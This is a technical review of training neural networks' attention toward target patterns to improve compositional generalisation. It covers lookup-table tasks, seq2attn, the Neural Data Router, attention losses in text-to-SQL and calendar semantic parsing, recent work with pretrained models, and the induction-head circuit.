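The second task, from *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian, 2018), has no intermediate results. It uses a simple language with 40 input symbols. The network must replace each input symbol with three output symbols from a set that belongs to that input symbol alone. Each input has many valid outputs, which makes it hard to succeed by memorising whole examples. The training set has 100,000 examples, each with five to ten input symbols and no repeated symbols in the input.

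Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Average accuracy was 99.85% on ordinary test data, 86.67% on inputs with repeated symbols, 64.36% on inputs of one to four symbols and 32.09% on inputs of 11 to 15. On the long inputs, accuracy ranged from 0.15% to 97.60%, although all the networks scored above 99.7% on the ordinary test. Networks that did well on repeated symbols tended to do badly on long inputs (a correlation of −0.71), so picking a seed that did well on one test could lower accuracy on the other.

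For this task, the target pattern points each output symbol to the input symbol it came from, so an input of three symbols has the targets 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Hupkes and colleagues again trained 50 networks of each kind. The guided networks were considerably more accurate across the tests, varied less from run to run and learned faster. They still didn't solve the task, and they overfitted, unlike the guided networks in the lookup experiment.

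The researchers decided when to stop training both the guided and baseline networks by using validation data with repeated symbols and lengths from 3 to 12. This data included examples like those in the harder tests, which may have raised the scores of both but doesn't bias the comparison between them.

### Peaked attention without the right positions

A guided head puts nearly all its weight on one word, while the baselines spread theirs over several. Hupkes and colleagues tested whether concentrated attention is enough to help, regardless of which word it falls on. They trained baselines with the Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the logits and sharpens the result until almost all the weight lands on one position. The network still had to learn which position to choose. They found no improvement like the one from Attentive Guidance.

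*Transcoding compositionally* (Korrel, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) also reports results for the same change. With the Gumbel softmax alone, accuracy was 34% on held-out inputs, 39% on held-out compositions and 8% on held-out tables. The baseline scored 38%, 43% and 8%. The two networks also differed in layer size, so the Gumbel softmax may not have caused the small drop on the first two tests.

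This control rules out concentrated attention as a sufficient explanation, but leaves open whether a guided network relies on its attention pattern. Because the encoder mixes earlier words into each state, a decoder with a perfect attention map could still recognise "001 t2 t1" as a whole from the state at t1 and produce a memorised answer. The guided networks' high scores on held-out compositions make this unlikely, but this evidence comes from their behaviour, and the attention map adds little to it.

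Neither paper reports a control that uses the same loss with equally sharp targets at the wrong positions. If networks trained this way also generalised, the gain would have to come from something other than the reading order, such as the extra training signal.

More recent work on transformers suggests that concentrated attention can speed up learning. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) compared full attention with top-k attention, where each position attends only to the k positions with the highest logits. The main comparison set k to 5 and used eight small tasks, including nested list operations and simple formal languages. Top-k attention learned faster on every task except one, which all the models learned almost immediately. It reached 95% training accuracy on the list task after 121 epochs, compared with 167 for full attention, and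 on another task after 6 epochs, compared with 53.

The gains on held-out data were much smaller. On the list task, final accuracy was 31.3% with top-k attention and 28.9% with full attention. On four of the eight tasks, accuracy was close to chance with every kind of attention. Restricting attention to fixed positions, such as the nearest neighbours, brought no consistent benefit, even though each position attended to as few others as in top-k attention. The advantage seems to depend on selecting positions according to the input.

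Ram and colleagues attribute the faster learning to a narrower range of logits entering the softmax. Dropping the low logits narrows this range, which makes the output less sensitive to small changes and gives gradient descent a smoother objective. The Gumbel softmax, by contrast, adds noise and, in the version Korrel and colleagues used, passes on only approximate gradients, which may be why it didn't help by itself. Ram and colleagues tested only on i.i.d. splits, so their results provide little evidence about generalisation to new combinations.

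### Longer compositions and oracle attention

Hupkes and colleagues also tested the guided networks on longer chains of tables than those used in training. Accuracy fell quickly as the chains grew, and the attention weights became diffuse. The networks had learned to read the first few words in order but had not learned a general rule for moving on to the next word.

Hupkes and colleagues then used oracle attention, replacing the computed attention weights with the correct ones. Accuracy was almost always perfect on both tasks, even for very long chains. The rest of the network could therefore do the lookups, and the weak point was producing the right weights. They suggested that the model might need two separate networks, one to produce the outputs and one to produce the attention pattern.

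The paper's description suggests that the oracle weights replaced the learning of attention altogether. If so, the experiment shows that the network can learn the task when its attention is always correct, but not that a network trained with the attention loss relies on the weights it computes. The recovery would show directly that the answers depend on attention if the researchers had inserted the oracle weights only at test time, into a network that had learned to compute its own.

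The drop on long chains also doesn't show whether the network uses the attention pattern, because an unfamiliar length could disturb the attention and the lookups separately. Inserting a wrong attention weight would be more informative. If the last step of "001 t2 t1" attended to t2 instead of t1, a network that uses the pattern should output t2's entry for 000.

In a follow-up, *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) measured how attention breaks down with length. They trained recurrent networks without an attention loss on chains of up to four tables and tested them on chains of five to nine. The best standard form of attention solved every chain of familiar length, but its accuracy dropped to zero once the chains were three tables longer than any in training. Over three versions of the task, the average squared difference between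 its attention and the correct pattern was about five times as large at nine tables as at familiar lengths. For another common form of attention, it was about eleven times as large.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure on longer chains to how these networks track position. An encoder can learn something like an internal counter, which works for the lengths in the training data and fails beyond them. They built an attention mechanism that can compute the next position from the previous one, for instance by moving one word to the right. The model with this mechanism did much better on long chains, and every result it output was correct. Its score still suffered because it often stopped too early, as if the decoder had also learned the usual length of an answer.

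Even with correct attention throughout, a network can fail on a long chain because it has learned a wrong rule for when to stop. The earlier oracle experiment could not have revealed this second problem, because Hupkes and colleagues forced every output to end after the right number of steps. Dubois and colleagues required the network to predict when to stop.

The gains shrank when the task required a less regular reading order. Dubois and colleagues reversed the input in one version and put irrelevant tables before the real ones in another. Their best mechanism got at most 40% of the answers fully right with one extra table and at most 5% with two, mostly because it stopped early.

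### What changed inside the guided networks

Baan and colleagues compared the internals of guided and baseline networks, each with 512 hidden units in both the encoder and the decoder. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's activations to identify the table the encoder had just read. They ranked the units by the size of their weights in the classifier and counted how many of the top units it needed to reach 95% of its full accuracy. It needed 2 units in the guided networks and 35 in the baselines. For identifying the current time step, the numbers were 2 and 40.

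When the classifier could use all the units, it identified the current table 98% of the time on the baselines and 100% on the guided networks. Both encoders therefore contain the table's name, as expected just after reading it. The attention loss concentrated that information in fewer units, which makes the network easier to inspect but doesn't by itself explain the guided networks' better answers.

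Both kinds of network use gated recurrent units, whose gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control the flow of information. The update gate determines how much of the old state the network replaces, and the reset gate determines how much of the old state it uses to compute the replacement. A classifier given either the decoder's update gates or its reset gates could identify the current table perfectly in the guided networks but only about half the time in the baselines. Always guessing the most common table would be right 12.5% of the time. The guided decoder therefore processes each table differently, which the baseline decoder does only partly.

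The gates were also more selective in the guided networks. In the baselines, the update gates were closed most of the time, so little new information entered the state after the start. Some update gates in the guided decoder were often fully open. Baan and colleagues suggest that these gates let in the input relevant to the current step.

Baan and colleagues also swapped parts between the two kinds of network to find out which parts matter. They took a part from a trained baseline, placed it in a trained guided network and froze it. Then they retrained the rest of the network with the attention loss to see whether the network could recover.

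| Baseline part frozen into a guided network | Accuracy on new compositions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Whole encoder | 0.17 |
| Whole decoder | 0.12 |
| Encoder embeddings | 0.75 |
| Encoder input weights | 0.89 |
| Encoder recurrent weights | 0.79 |
| Decoder embeddings | 0.31 |
| Decoder input weights | 0.60 |
| Decoder recurrent weights | 0.91 |

The increases to 0.89 and 0.91 may be due to chance, since they are small compared with the differences between guided networks, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. The drop to 0.31 with the baseline's decoder embeddings is more interesting. The decoder receives its own previous output through these vectors, and in a composition that output is the string to look up next. Baan and colleagues also found that the decoder embeddings had much larger weights in the guided networks than in the baselines. These findings suggest that the guided networks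 feed each intermediate result into the next lookup and that the baselines do so only weakly. Changing the previous output and observing the effect on the next answer would test this directly.

A baseline given a frozen encoder or decoder from a guided network, then retrained without the attention loss, reached only 0.02. Having one good component does not lead the other to learn the stepwise solution.

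The scores for whole encoders and decoders may also be low because two networks trained separately can represent the same information in incompatible ways. Freezing half of one inside the other could then lower the score even if both had been guided. Swapping parts between two guided networks would show how much of the drop comes from this incompatibility, but Baan and colleagues don't report such a swap. The problem affects swaps of smaller parts less, since some of them don't lower the score at all.

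Baan and colleagues kept only the 5% of units with the largest weights in the guided networks, about 26 in the encoder and 26 in the decoder. Accuracy on new compositions fell from 82.3% to 12.4%, so the discarded units had been contributing. After 20 more epochs of training, the pruned networks reached 92.5%. A few dozen units are enough to hold the solution, yet Hupkes and colleagues found that small networks trained from scratch often failed to reach it. The extra units seem to help training find the solution more than they help to store it. Baan and colleagues pruned only guided networks and retrained them with the same procedure as before, so the result doesn't show that the attention loss makes such small networks possible.

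### Building the reading order into the architecture

Attentive Guidance needs a target pattern for every training example, but these patterns are unavailable for most real tasks. Korrel and colleagues looked for an architecture that would learn the right pattern without them. Their design, seq2attn, adds a third recurrent network between the encoder and the decoder, solely to determine where to attend. This follows the earlier suggestion to separate the attention pattern from the outputs.

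Seq2attn also limits what the decoder receives. It uses the encoder's states to choose a position, but passes on only the context-free embedding of the word there. The decoder starts from a fixed vector, whereas an ordinary decoder starts from the encoder's final state, which summarises the whole input. Seq2attn also multiplies the decoder's state by the selected embedding, so that the current word affects everything the decoder does. With the Gumbel softmax, the decoder gets exactly one word at a time.

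Seq2attn, trained without attention targets, scored 100% on held-out inputs, held-out compositions and held-out tables in all ten training runs. Its attention moved through the input in the correct order. Korrel and colleagues then added its components to an ordinary network individually and in combination.

| Components added to the baseline | Held-out inputs | Held-out compositions | Held-out tables |
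|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel softmax | 34% | 39% | 8% |
| Separate attention network | 43% | 47% | 4% |
| Word embeddings as values | 83% | 85% | 31% |
| Multiplying the state by the selected word | 86% | 92% | 30% |
| Embeddings and separate network | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Everything except the Gumbel softmax | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two changes that helped most on their own both tie the output more closely to the selected word. In an ordinary network, the decoder can get information about the whole input from any encoder state, so training puts little pressure on it to select the right position. When the decoder receives only a single word, it can't answer correctly without selecting the right one. The architecture therefore makes the decoder use its attention, which an attention loss does not guarantee.

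The Gumbel softmax did not improve the baseline, but the network with every other component and no Gumbel softmax scored only 67%, with a standard deviation of 47 points on each test. Two perfect runs and one complete failure would give these numbers. Choosing a single word seems to make success more reliable once the network depends on that choice.

On SCAN, Korrel and colleagues tested commands containing "jump around right" after removing every "around right" from the training data. Accuracy rose from 0.26% with the ordinary network to 36.23% with seq2attn. Most of the errors occurred when the network attended to "around" at a step for turning right and then produced a left turn, because "around" had always come with "left" in training. When it attended to "right", the turn was correct. Since the output followed the attention in both cases, these results are better evidence that the network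 uses its attention than a correct attention pattern alongside a correct answer would be.

They also trained seq2attn with exceptions to "t1 t2", changing the answers for three of its eight inputs. Early in training, the network gave the regular answers to all eight, contradicting three of its training examples. It memorised the exceptions only later, so it appears to learn the general rule first. The ordinary network showed no such phase on this task.

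Transformers needed different changes. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) trained networks on chains of one to five tables and tested them on chains of nine or ten. The networks had to output only the final result. A standard transformer scored 0.13 when the tables were listed in the order they were applied and 0.12 in reverse order. A plain LSTM, a recurrent network without attention, scored 1.00 in the forward order and 0.22 in reverse.

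The LSTM's perfect score shows that a recurrent network can learn stepwise lookup without attention targets or intermediate results if it reads the words in the right order. Training on chains of up to five tables probably helped, because each table appeared after many different tables. The test was also different, because it used longer chains and didn't withhold particular pairs of tables or keep some tables out of all compositions.

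Csordás and colleagues added geometric attention and a copy gate to the transformer. With geometric attention, each position favours the nearest word that matches its query. The copy gate lets a position pass its vector unchanged to the next layer, so a table name can be kept until the string it applies to is ready. With both changes, the network scored 1.00 in either order, and its attention maps resembled a plausible sequence of steps. Geometric attention without the gate scored only 0.16 and 0.15, because the network still needs a way to keep the later tables intact until they are applied.

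## Word and phrase alignments in translating questions to programs

Lookup tables have a fixed reading order, so a simple rule can supply every attention target. Ordinary questions have no such order, but their words often correspond to parts of the program that expresses the question. Semantic parsing translates a sentence into such a program, for example a database query for a question about rivers. A parser that has learned to output a maximum operation for "largest" should do the same in a question with an unfamiliar structure. An attention loss can train this link directly, with a target pattern that puts each program token's attention weight on the words it translates.

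### The program split

Ordinary test sets for semantic parsing contain many new questions but few new kinds of program. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, pointed out that such sets mostly measure whether a parser can handle different wordings. They proposed a second split to test whether the parser can write new queries.

A program template is a program with its names replaced by placeholders. "How long is the Missouri?" and "What length is the Rio Grande?" share a template, a query for the length of river_name0. An i.i.d. split can put one of these questions in the training set and the other in the test set, so a parser can answer the test question by recalling the template. A program split, also called a query split, puts all questions that share a template in the same set. Every template in the test set is then new to the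 parser, although its parts occur in training.

Oren and colleagues made both splits for four data sets whose programs are written in SQL, the standard database language. GeoQuery has questions about US geography, ATIS about flights, Scholar about academic papers and Advising about university courses. In the i.i.d. split of Advising, all 446 test questions have a template that also occurs in training.

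### Targets from a word aligner

An attention loss requires links between question words and program tokens for every training example, and these data sets don't include them. Oren and colleagues therefore treated questions and programs as two languages and ran the word aligner FastAlign on the training pairs.

An aligner of this kind first treats every word in a question as a possible source of every token in its program. Across many question-program pairs, the token paper.paperid keeps occurring with the word "papers" while the other words vary. The aligner therefore raises its estimated probability for that link and lowers its estimates for competing links, and repeating the estimation widens the gap.

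One of the Scholar questions is "What papers has authorname0 written?" A person would probably match its program to the words like this:

| Part of the program | Purpose | Matching words |
|---|---|---|
| select distinct paper.paperid | Return the papers | "papers" |
| author.authorname = "authorname0" | Choose the author | "authorname0" |
| writes.authorid = author.authorid | Connect authors to the table of who wrote what | "written", or none |
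| writes.paperid = paper.paperid | Connect that table to the papers | "written", or none |

The set loss uses the aligner's links as targets. For example, when the parser is learning to output paper.paperid, the loss falls as the attention weight on "papers" rises. The parser needs the aligner only during training.

### Gains on withheld templates

The basic parser was a recurrent encoder–decoder, and Oren and colleagues also tried two additions to it. The first was ELMo, a pretrained network that gives each word a vector suited to its context. The second was coverage, which gives the decoder the running totals used to compute the coverage penalty as an extra input. In the best version, tuning set the weight of the penalty itself to zero.

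The scores below are averages over the four SQL data sets, with five training runs for each. An answer counts as correct only if the program is identical to the reference.

| Parser | I.i.d. split, no attention loss | I.i.d. split, attention loss | Program split, no attention loss | Program split, attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 74.9 | 73.3 | 10.8 | 18.5 |
| With ELMo | 76.2 | 73.7 | 15.9 | 20.3 |
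| With coverage | 75.3 | 72.4 | 17.0 | 23.5 |
| With ELMo and coverage | 76.2 | 72.0 | 24.1 | 25.4 |

The attention loss raised the basic parser's score by 7.7 points on the program split and lowered it by 1.6 on the i.i.d. split. When the parser already had ELMo and coverage, the attention loss added only 1.3 points on the program split and lowered the i.i.d. score by 4.2. Most of the rise from 10.8 to 25.4 on the program split therefore comes from ELMo and coverage, which together reach 24.1 without any attention targets. Coverage and the attention loss may partly overlap in effect, since both discourage the parser from ignoring words that would distinguish a new question from a familiar one.

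The averages also hide large differences between the data sets. These are the scores on the program split:

| Data set | Basic parser | Basic parser, attention loss | ELMo and coverage | ELMo and coverage, attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| ATIS | 12.3 | 28.3 | 34.4 | 34.3 |
| GeoQuery | 19.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 34.1 |
| Scholar | 11.6 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 28.2 |

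ATIS accounts for about half of the basic parser's average gain. The stronger parser's whole gain comes from GeoQuery, where 5.7 points correspond to about five of the 91 test questions.

The near-total failure on Advising depends partly on which templates the split withholds. The 414 test questions use only 17 templates, so each template accounts for about six points on average. On the development set, which has 20 other withheld templates, the basic parser scored 9.8 without the attention loss and 18.0 with it.

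Oren and colleagues summarise their results with a relative gap, the share of i.i.d. accuracy that a parser loses on the program split. The best parser reduced this gap from 84.6% to 62.2%. The gap also shrinks if only i.i.d. accuracy falls. This happened on Scholar, where adding the attention loss to the parser with ELMo and coverage lowered i.i.d. accuracy from 65.1% to 57.7% and left program-split accuracy unchanged, so the gap fell from 56.7% to 51.1%.

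Tuning may also hide some of the harm done by the attention loss. The researchers used development data to choose the loss's weight from six values, including zero. A parser listed as trained with the loss could therefore have been trained without it wherever the loss lowered development accuracy.

With the attention loss, the basic parser's mistakes were less often memorised templates. Without the loss, 75.7% of its wrong answers on the development questions were templates it had seen in training. The loss reduced this share to 62.6%, while the share that were new but wrong templates rose from 19.6% to 29.0%. Repeating fewer memorised templates isn't enough to get the program right, though. Another parser built its programs from grammar rules, and about 70% of its errors were new templates. It scored 14.1 on the program split, and the attention loss raised this only to 15.8.

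### Almost no effect on DROP

The fifth data set, DROP, has questions about passages on history and American football. The attention loss lowered the basic parser's program-split score from 1.6 to 1.3, a difference of about one question in 385. On the i.i.d. split, the score rose from 45.4 to 49.4, so the loss affected what the parser learned.

Once names are removed, a DROP program contains only operations. A question about how much longer one touchdown was than another becomes a subtraction with a maximum, a minimum and a filter inside it. SQL programs keep table and column names, which tie them to words such as "papers" and "population". When Oren and colleagues removed these names from the SQL templates too and split the data again, average development accuracy fell from 14.5 to 9.8. This partly explains why DROP is hard. It may also explain why the attention targets didn't help, since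 the main difficulty in DROP is arranging the operations, and linking "longest" to a maximum doesn't show where the maximum belongs.

The parser built from grammar rules did better on DROP with ELMo, reaching 13.2 without the attention loss and 12.2 with it. It also depended on balanced training data, scoring 0.8 before the researchers limited each template to 20 training examples.

### From words to phrases

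A single program token often depends on a whole phrase. The program for "Add meeting with Jean's manager on Wednesday at 2 PM" creates an event, with attendees=FindManager(recipient=Jean) as one of its arguments. A word aligner might link FindManager to "manager" and Jean to "Jean", but the parser also needs the word "with" to identify the manager as someone to invite.

Yin and colleagues therefore train the parser to attend to the whole phrase for every token in the argument. Their algorithm turns word links into links between spans:

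1. Run the aligner GIZA++ on the training pairs to get word links.
2. Divide each program into a sketch, here the outer call to CreateEvent, and sub-programs, here the attendees and the start time.
3. For each sub-program, collect every word that has a link to any of its tokens.
4. Extend these words to one continuous span, from the first linked word to the last.
5. Link every token in the sub-program to every word in the span.
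6. Link the remaining program tokens, which belong to the sketch, to the words that no sub-program has claimed.

Suppose GIZA++ links attendees to "with", Jean to "Jean" and FindManager to "manager". The sub-program's span is then "with Jean 's manager", which has four tokens because the tokeniser separates the 's. Each token of the sub-program has a target weight of 0.25 on each of these four tokens, while the target weight for CreateEvent goes on "Add meeting" and any other leftover words. The loss is the squared error between the attention weights and these targets.

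Step 4 doesn't suit every data set. In "What did M1's female art director direct and edit?", the sub-program that identifies M1's art director matches "M1 's" and "art director", which are separated by "female". For data like this, the algorithm keeps the two phrases as separate spans and leaves out the word between them.

### Results on calendar requests

To test the method, Yin and colleagues built SMCalFlow-CS from people's requests to a digital assistant. The training set has 24,763 requests to create events and 641 questions about who works with whom. The compositional test has requests that combine the two, such as "Add a meeting with my manager after lunch."

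The researchers considered this too hard without any examples, so they added between 16 and 128 combined requests to the training data. They made sure these examples covered a list of common patterns, such as "with my manager" and "with Tom's reports". The test is therefore less strict than the program split, because the training data includes a few cases of the combination the parser must handle.

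These are the scores on combined requests for a parser with a BERT encoder (a pretrained transformer) and a recurrent decoder, averaged over five runs:

| Combined requests in training | No attention loss | Word targets | Span targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.6 | 39.7 | 46.8 |
| 32 | 53.5 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| 64 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| 128 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

Span targets add 13.2 points with 16 examples but only 3.0 with 128. Doubling the number of examples from 16 to 32 adds 19.9 points without any attention loss, so a developer who can write 16 more examples gains more from them than from the loss. Combining the two helps further, with span targets and 32 examples reaching 61.7. Accuracy on requests that need one skill stayed at about 83%, whereas i.i.d. scores fell in Oren and colleagues' experiment.

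The attention loss also made training more consistent. The reported spread between runs fell from 7.2 points to 1.2 with 16 examples, and from 10.3 to 2.2 with 32. Without the loss, whether a parser learned the combination depended a good deal on the random seed.

A parser whose decoder writes the sketch first and fills in the details later scored 40.6 with 16 examples. Span targets raised its score to 47.4. The simpler parser scored 46.8 with the same targets, so on this task the loss provided most of the benefit expected from the special decoder.

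The results also depend on how the programs are written. An earlier version of the data ordered the arguments differently and used slightly different notation. On that version, with 16 examples, the simpler parser scored 37.7 without the attention loss and 54.9 with span targets, a gain of 17.2 points. The quality of the alignments had not noticeably changed, and Yin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

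### Mixed results on CFQ and ATIS

Yin and colleagues trained T5-base, a pretrained transformer, on the three compositional splits (MCD1 to MCD3) of CFQ, the large set of film questions. They also separated conjunctive questions, which only join names and relations with "and", from recursive ones, which chain relations. "Was M1 directed and edited by M2 and M3?" is conjunctive, and "Was M1 influenced by a German writer?" is recursive.

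| Split and type of question | No attention loss | Word targets | Span targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD1, conjunctive | 55.8 | 44.9 | 48.2 |
| MCD1, recursive | 77.4 | 86.4 | 80.5 |
| MCD2, conjunctive | 34.8 | 32.4 | 34.8 |
| MCD2, recursive | 29.4 | 32.7 | 36.4 |
| MCD3, conjunctive | 21.6 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
| MCD3, recursive | 34.4 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
| Average of the three splits | 39.5 | 37.4 | 39.1 |

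Recursive questions improved on every split and conjunctive ones mostly got worse, so the average barely changed with span targets and fell by about two points with word targets. The drop on conjunctive questions in MCD3 is probably smaller than it looks. The other results for this split imply that about 35% of its questions are recursive. With that share, the overall baseline score of 23.0 implies a baseline of about 17 on conjunctive questions, not the reported 21.6. In a separate comparison over three runs, Yin and colleagues report 17.7.

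Spreading the attention target evenly over an aligned span works poorly for lists. The span "M2, M3, M4 and M5" has seven tokens, so each one, including the commas, gets a target of 1/7. When the decoder has to write M4, the loss trains it to attend as much to M2 as to M4. In one of the researchers' examples, a question about a film that M1, M2 and M3 were involved in, the parser trained this way wrote only M1.

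They then tried a looser loss, which penalises only the weight that falls outside the aligned words and does not constrain how the rest is divided. In the comparison over three runs, T5-base scored 61.7 on MCD1 without an attention loss, 56.6 with even span targets and 64.7 with the looser loss. Averaged over the three splits, the scores were 39.2, 38.3 and 40.6. The gain came mainly from MCD1, as MCD2 improved by only 1.5 points and MCD3 fell slightly.

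The looser loss did worse than even targets on the calendar requests. With 32 combined examples, it scored 63.0, against 67.3 for even targets and 55.2 for no attention loss, and its best and worst runs were 8.3 points apart. Yin and colleagues think that a parser that can distribute attention freely within a span may focus on a single word and lose the benefit of the phrase. On the recursive questions in CFQ, they found that parsers trained with the looser loss often confused which name played which role. The better form of the loss therefore depends on whether a token needs one word or the whole phrase, which a span-alignment algorithm doesn't indicate.

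On ATIS, the researchers started from Oren and colleagues' best parser, which uses ELMo and coverage. Accuracy on the program split was 34.4 without the attention loss, 34.5 with word targets and 35.0 (standard deviation 2.0) with span targets. Accuracy on the i.i.d. split fell from 74.5 to 72.5 with word targets and to 74.0 with span targets. Oren and colleagues had also found no improvement for this parser on ATIS, using a different aligner and form of the loss, so the null result seems reliable.

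### Whether the parser uses its attention

Yin and colleagues offer some evidence that a parser's attention affects its answers. They examined how a parser trained with span targets and 64 combined requests filled in the attendees of a meeting in new combinations. The parser got the attendees right 86% of the time when it put an average of at least 90% of its attention weight on the aligned span, and 70% of the time otherwise.

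This correlation doesn't show that the answers depend on the attention weights. A phrase the parser has seen in training, such as "with my manager", is easier to parse, which could lead to both well-placed attention and a correct answer. In a recurrent decoder, the same internal state helps to determine the attention weights and the next token, so a state that reflects a familiar phrase can produce well-placed attention and the correct token even if the token doesn't depend on the weights.

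A wrong answer could also cause poor attention. The average covers every step of the sub-program, so it includes the steps after a mistake. A parser that wrongly begins with FindTeam instead of FindManager may attend to other words for the remaining steps. The aligned span may also be wrong in unusual sentences, which are probably harder to translate too.

The 70% is evidence against a strong dependence on the span, because most answers were right even when the attention missed the 90% mark, although some of those cases may have missed it only narrowly. In a clearer example from CFQ, T5-base, trained with the looser loss, correctly wrote all seven names from a question that listed M1 to M7, without attending to each name separately. The loss applied only to the last of its 12 decoder layers, so the names could have reached the output through the others.

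A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which may be short. In an example in *C²DLM* (2025), from a language model that answers questions about health, "Exercise" received less attention than "Hormones" but ranked above it when the ranking included the lengths of the value vectors.

An intervention could directly test whether attention affects the parser's output. In a request that mentions both Monica's boss and Adam's boss, a researcher could move the attention from "Monica" to "Adam" while the parser writes the name, and see whether the name changes. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Oren and colleagues report such a test.

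### Noisy alignments as an explanation

Yin and colleagues suspect that poor alignments explain the lack of progress on ATIS. SQL programs contain many parts that no word in the question expresses, such as the conditions that connect tables in the Scholar example. An aligner can still link such a part to a word that often happens to occur with it, and the loss then trains the parser to attend to that word. Another difficulty is that FastAlign favours links between words at similar relative positions, which suits many pairs of languages better than it suits SQL, whose clauses come in a fixed order whatever the question.

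Before using the alignments, the researchers removed links between symbols such as "=" and common words such as "the". On CFQ, they also removed links to the variables that stand for unnamed people and films. On ATIS, they built spans only for the tables and conditions with a recognisable counterpart in the question, and gave the sketch no targets.

Noise is plausibly part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit all the results. Yin and colleagues describe the alignments in ATIS as much noisier than those in the other two data sets, yet ATIS gave Oren and colleagues' basic parser its largest gain, 16 points. The gain disappeared only in the parser with ELMo and coverage, which suggests that those additions already provided what the parser could learn from the attention targets. On CFQ, replacing even targets with the looser loss raised the MCD1 score by 8.1 points using links from the same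 aligner, so the form of the target was a larger problem there than the quality of the links.

Human alignments remove most of the noise. *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adds SQL programs to 11,276 questions about tables and marks which part of each question matches which part of the program. An attention loss on these links, together with an extra task of identifying the columns mentioned in the question, improved accuracy by 4.4 points over strong baselines. Oracle experiments, which use the correct alignments, suggested room for up to 23.9 points more. A parser given clean targets in training captured only a small part of the possible benefit. This resembles the lookup experiments, where networks did almost perfectly with oracle attention but couldn't always produce the right weights themselves. Shi and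 colleagues used ordinary cross-validation, so their results don't show how much clean alignments would help with templates withheld from training.

An alignment can also serve as input. Sun, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explicit Lexico-logical Alignments in Text-to-SQL Parsing*, first predict which phrases match which parts of the database, then give these matches to the parser as extra context. On the same data set, this method beat the previous best result by 3.4 points.

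Neither Oren and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report training a parser on shuffled alignments, which would show how much of the gain depends on correct links. The lookup experiments also lack a control with deliberately wrong targets.

### Pretrained models since 2025

Larger pretrained models have exceeded these scores without an attention loss. T5-base averaged 39.5 on the three CFQ splits, while Fu and Liu's fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 81.1, and 83.9 after reinforcement learning. Withheld templates remain harder, and on a template split of GeoQuery, fine-tuned Llama reached 50.4 and Qwen-2.5-7B 73.7. Reinforcement learning raised their best scores to 52.5 and 77.9. These programs use a shorter notation than SQL, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the 34.1 that Oren and colleagues' best parser reached on GeoQuery.

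SMCalFlow-CS is still in use, but often with models that learn from examples in the prompt. *Diverse In-Context Example Selection After Decomposing Programs and Aligned Utterances* (2025) uses alignments between sentences and programs to choose those examples for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models. The alignments change the model's input without directly adjusting its attention weights.

Several teams have trained the attention of pretrained models since 2025, but not to handle new program templates. *AttnLink* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the work above. It fine-tunes Qwen models of up to 9 billion parameters to find the tables and columns that a question needs. The prompt lists all the candidates, and the loss trains one head in the final layer to attend to the right ones from the last position of the prompt. The targets come from the names in the reference SQL program,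 which avoids the noise a word aligner would add.

Song and colleagues, like Oren and colleagues, started with a set loss. Used alone, it gave nearly all the weight to a few easy columns and very little to other necessary columns. The gradient of the set loss predicts this widening gap. They fixed it by adding a second term that penalises any correct column whose share falls below a minimum, which worked better than requiring equal shares.

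The trained head ranked columns much better than the best head of the untrained model. On BIRD, a benchmark with large databases, its score on a 100-point measure of ranking quality rose from 79.8 to 95.9. A separate model then wrote the SQL from the selected columns. With Qwen3.5-9B as the second model, the share of BIRD queries that returned the right result rose from 67.2% with the untrained head to 69.1% with the trained one. The attention weights directly determine which columns the second model sees, so this result doesn't show whether a model trained this way would write better programs itself.

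*JOLT-SQL* (2025) restricts attention more strictly. While the model learns to write queries, a mask hides all of the database description except the correct items and a few deliberately added wrong ones.

*Look at Where You Think* (2026) used an attention loss to improve the accuracy of a model that reasons about images by 2.1 points. *CAT* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied an attention loss to text models of up to 8 billion parameters. Guided by a few examples written by people, a second language model marked which words in each training example should influence which others. The loss then raised the attention to the marked words, averaged over all heads and layers.

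In the main test, the model predicts the risk of lung cancer from a list of attributes. An irrelevant attribute such as clothing size correlates with a relevant one such as weight in the training data, but not in the test data. With a medium-sized training set, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 64.5% to 90.5%. The gain was much smaller with less training data (86.25% to 89.0%) and with more (88.25% to 89.25%), so the largest gain reflects an unusually low baseline at one training-set size. On mathematics and reasoning questions, the same model's average rose from 79.0% to 80.1%.

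## Assigned roles for transformer heads in chained reasoning

The parsing experiments linked each piece of output to words in the question. Chained reasoning also requires one head to produce a result that a later head uses. An attention loss could give each head its own target pattern, so that together they carry out a procedure the researcher chose. The smallest well-understood chain of this kind is the induction circuit, which language models develop in ordinary training.

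### The induction circuit

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose "K R" occurred earlier in a text and the current token is K. The circuit makes R more likely as the next token, in two stages:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of R then also contains the information that K came just before.
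2. An induction head in a later layer compares the current token, K, with this copied information. It attends to R, because K came before it, and raises the probability of R.

The rule works for any K and R, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It needs two layers, and Olsson and colleagues had earlier found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

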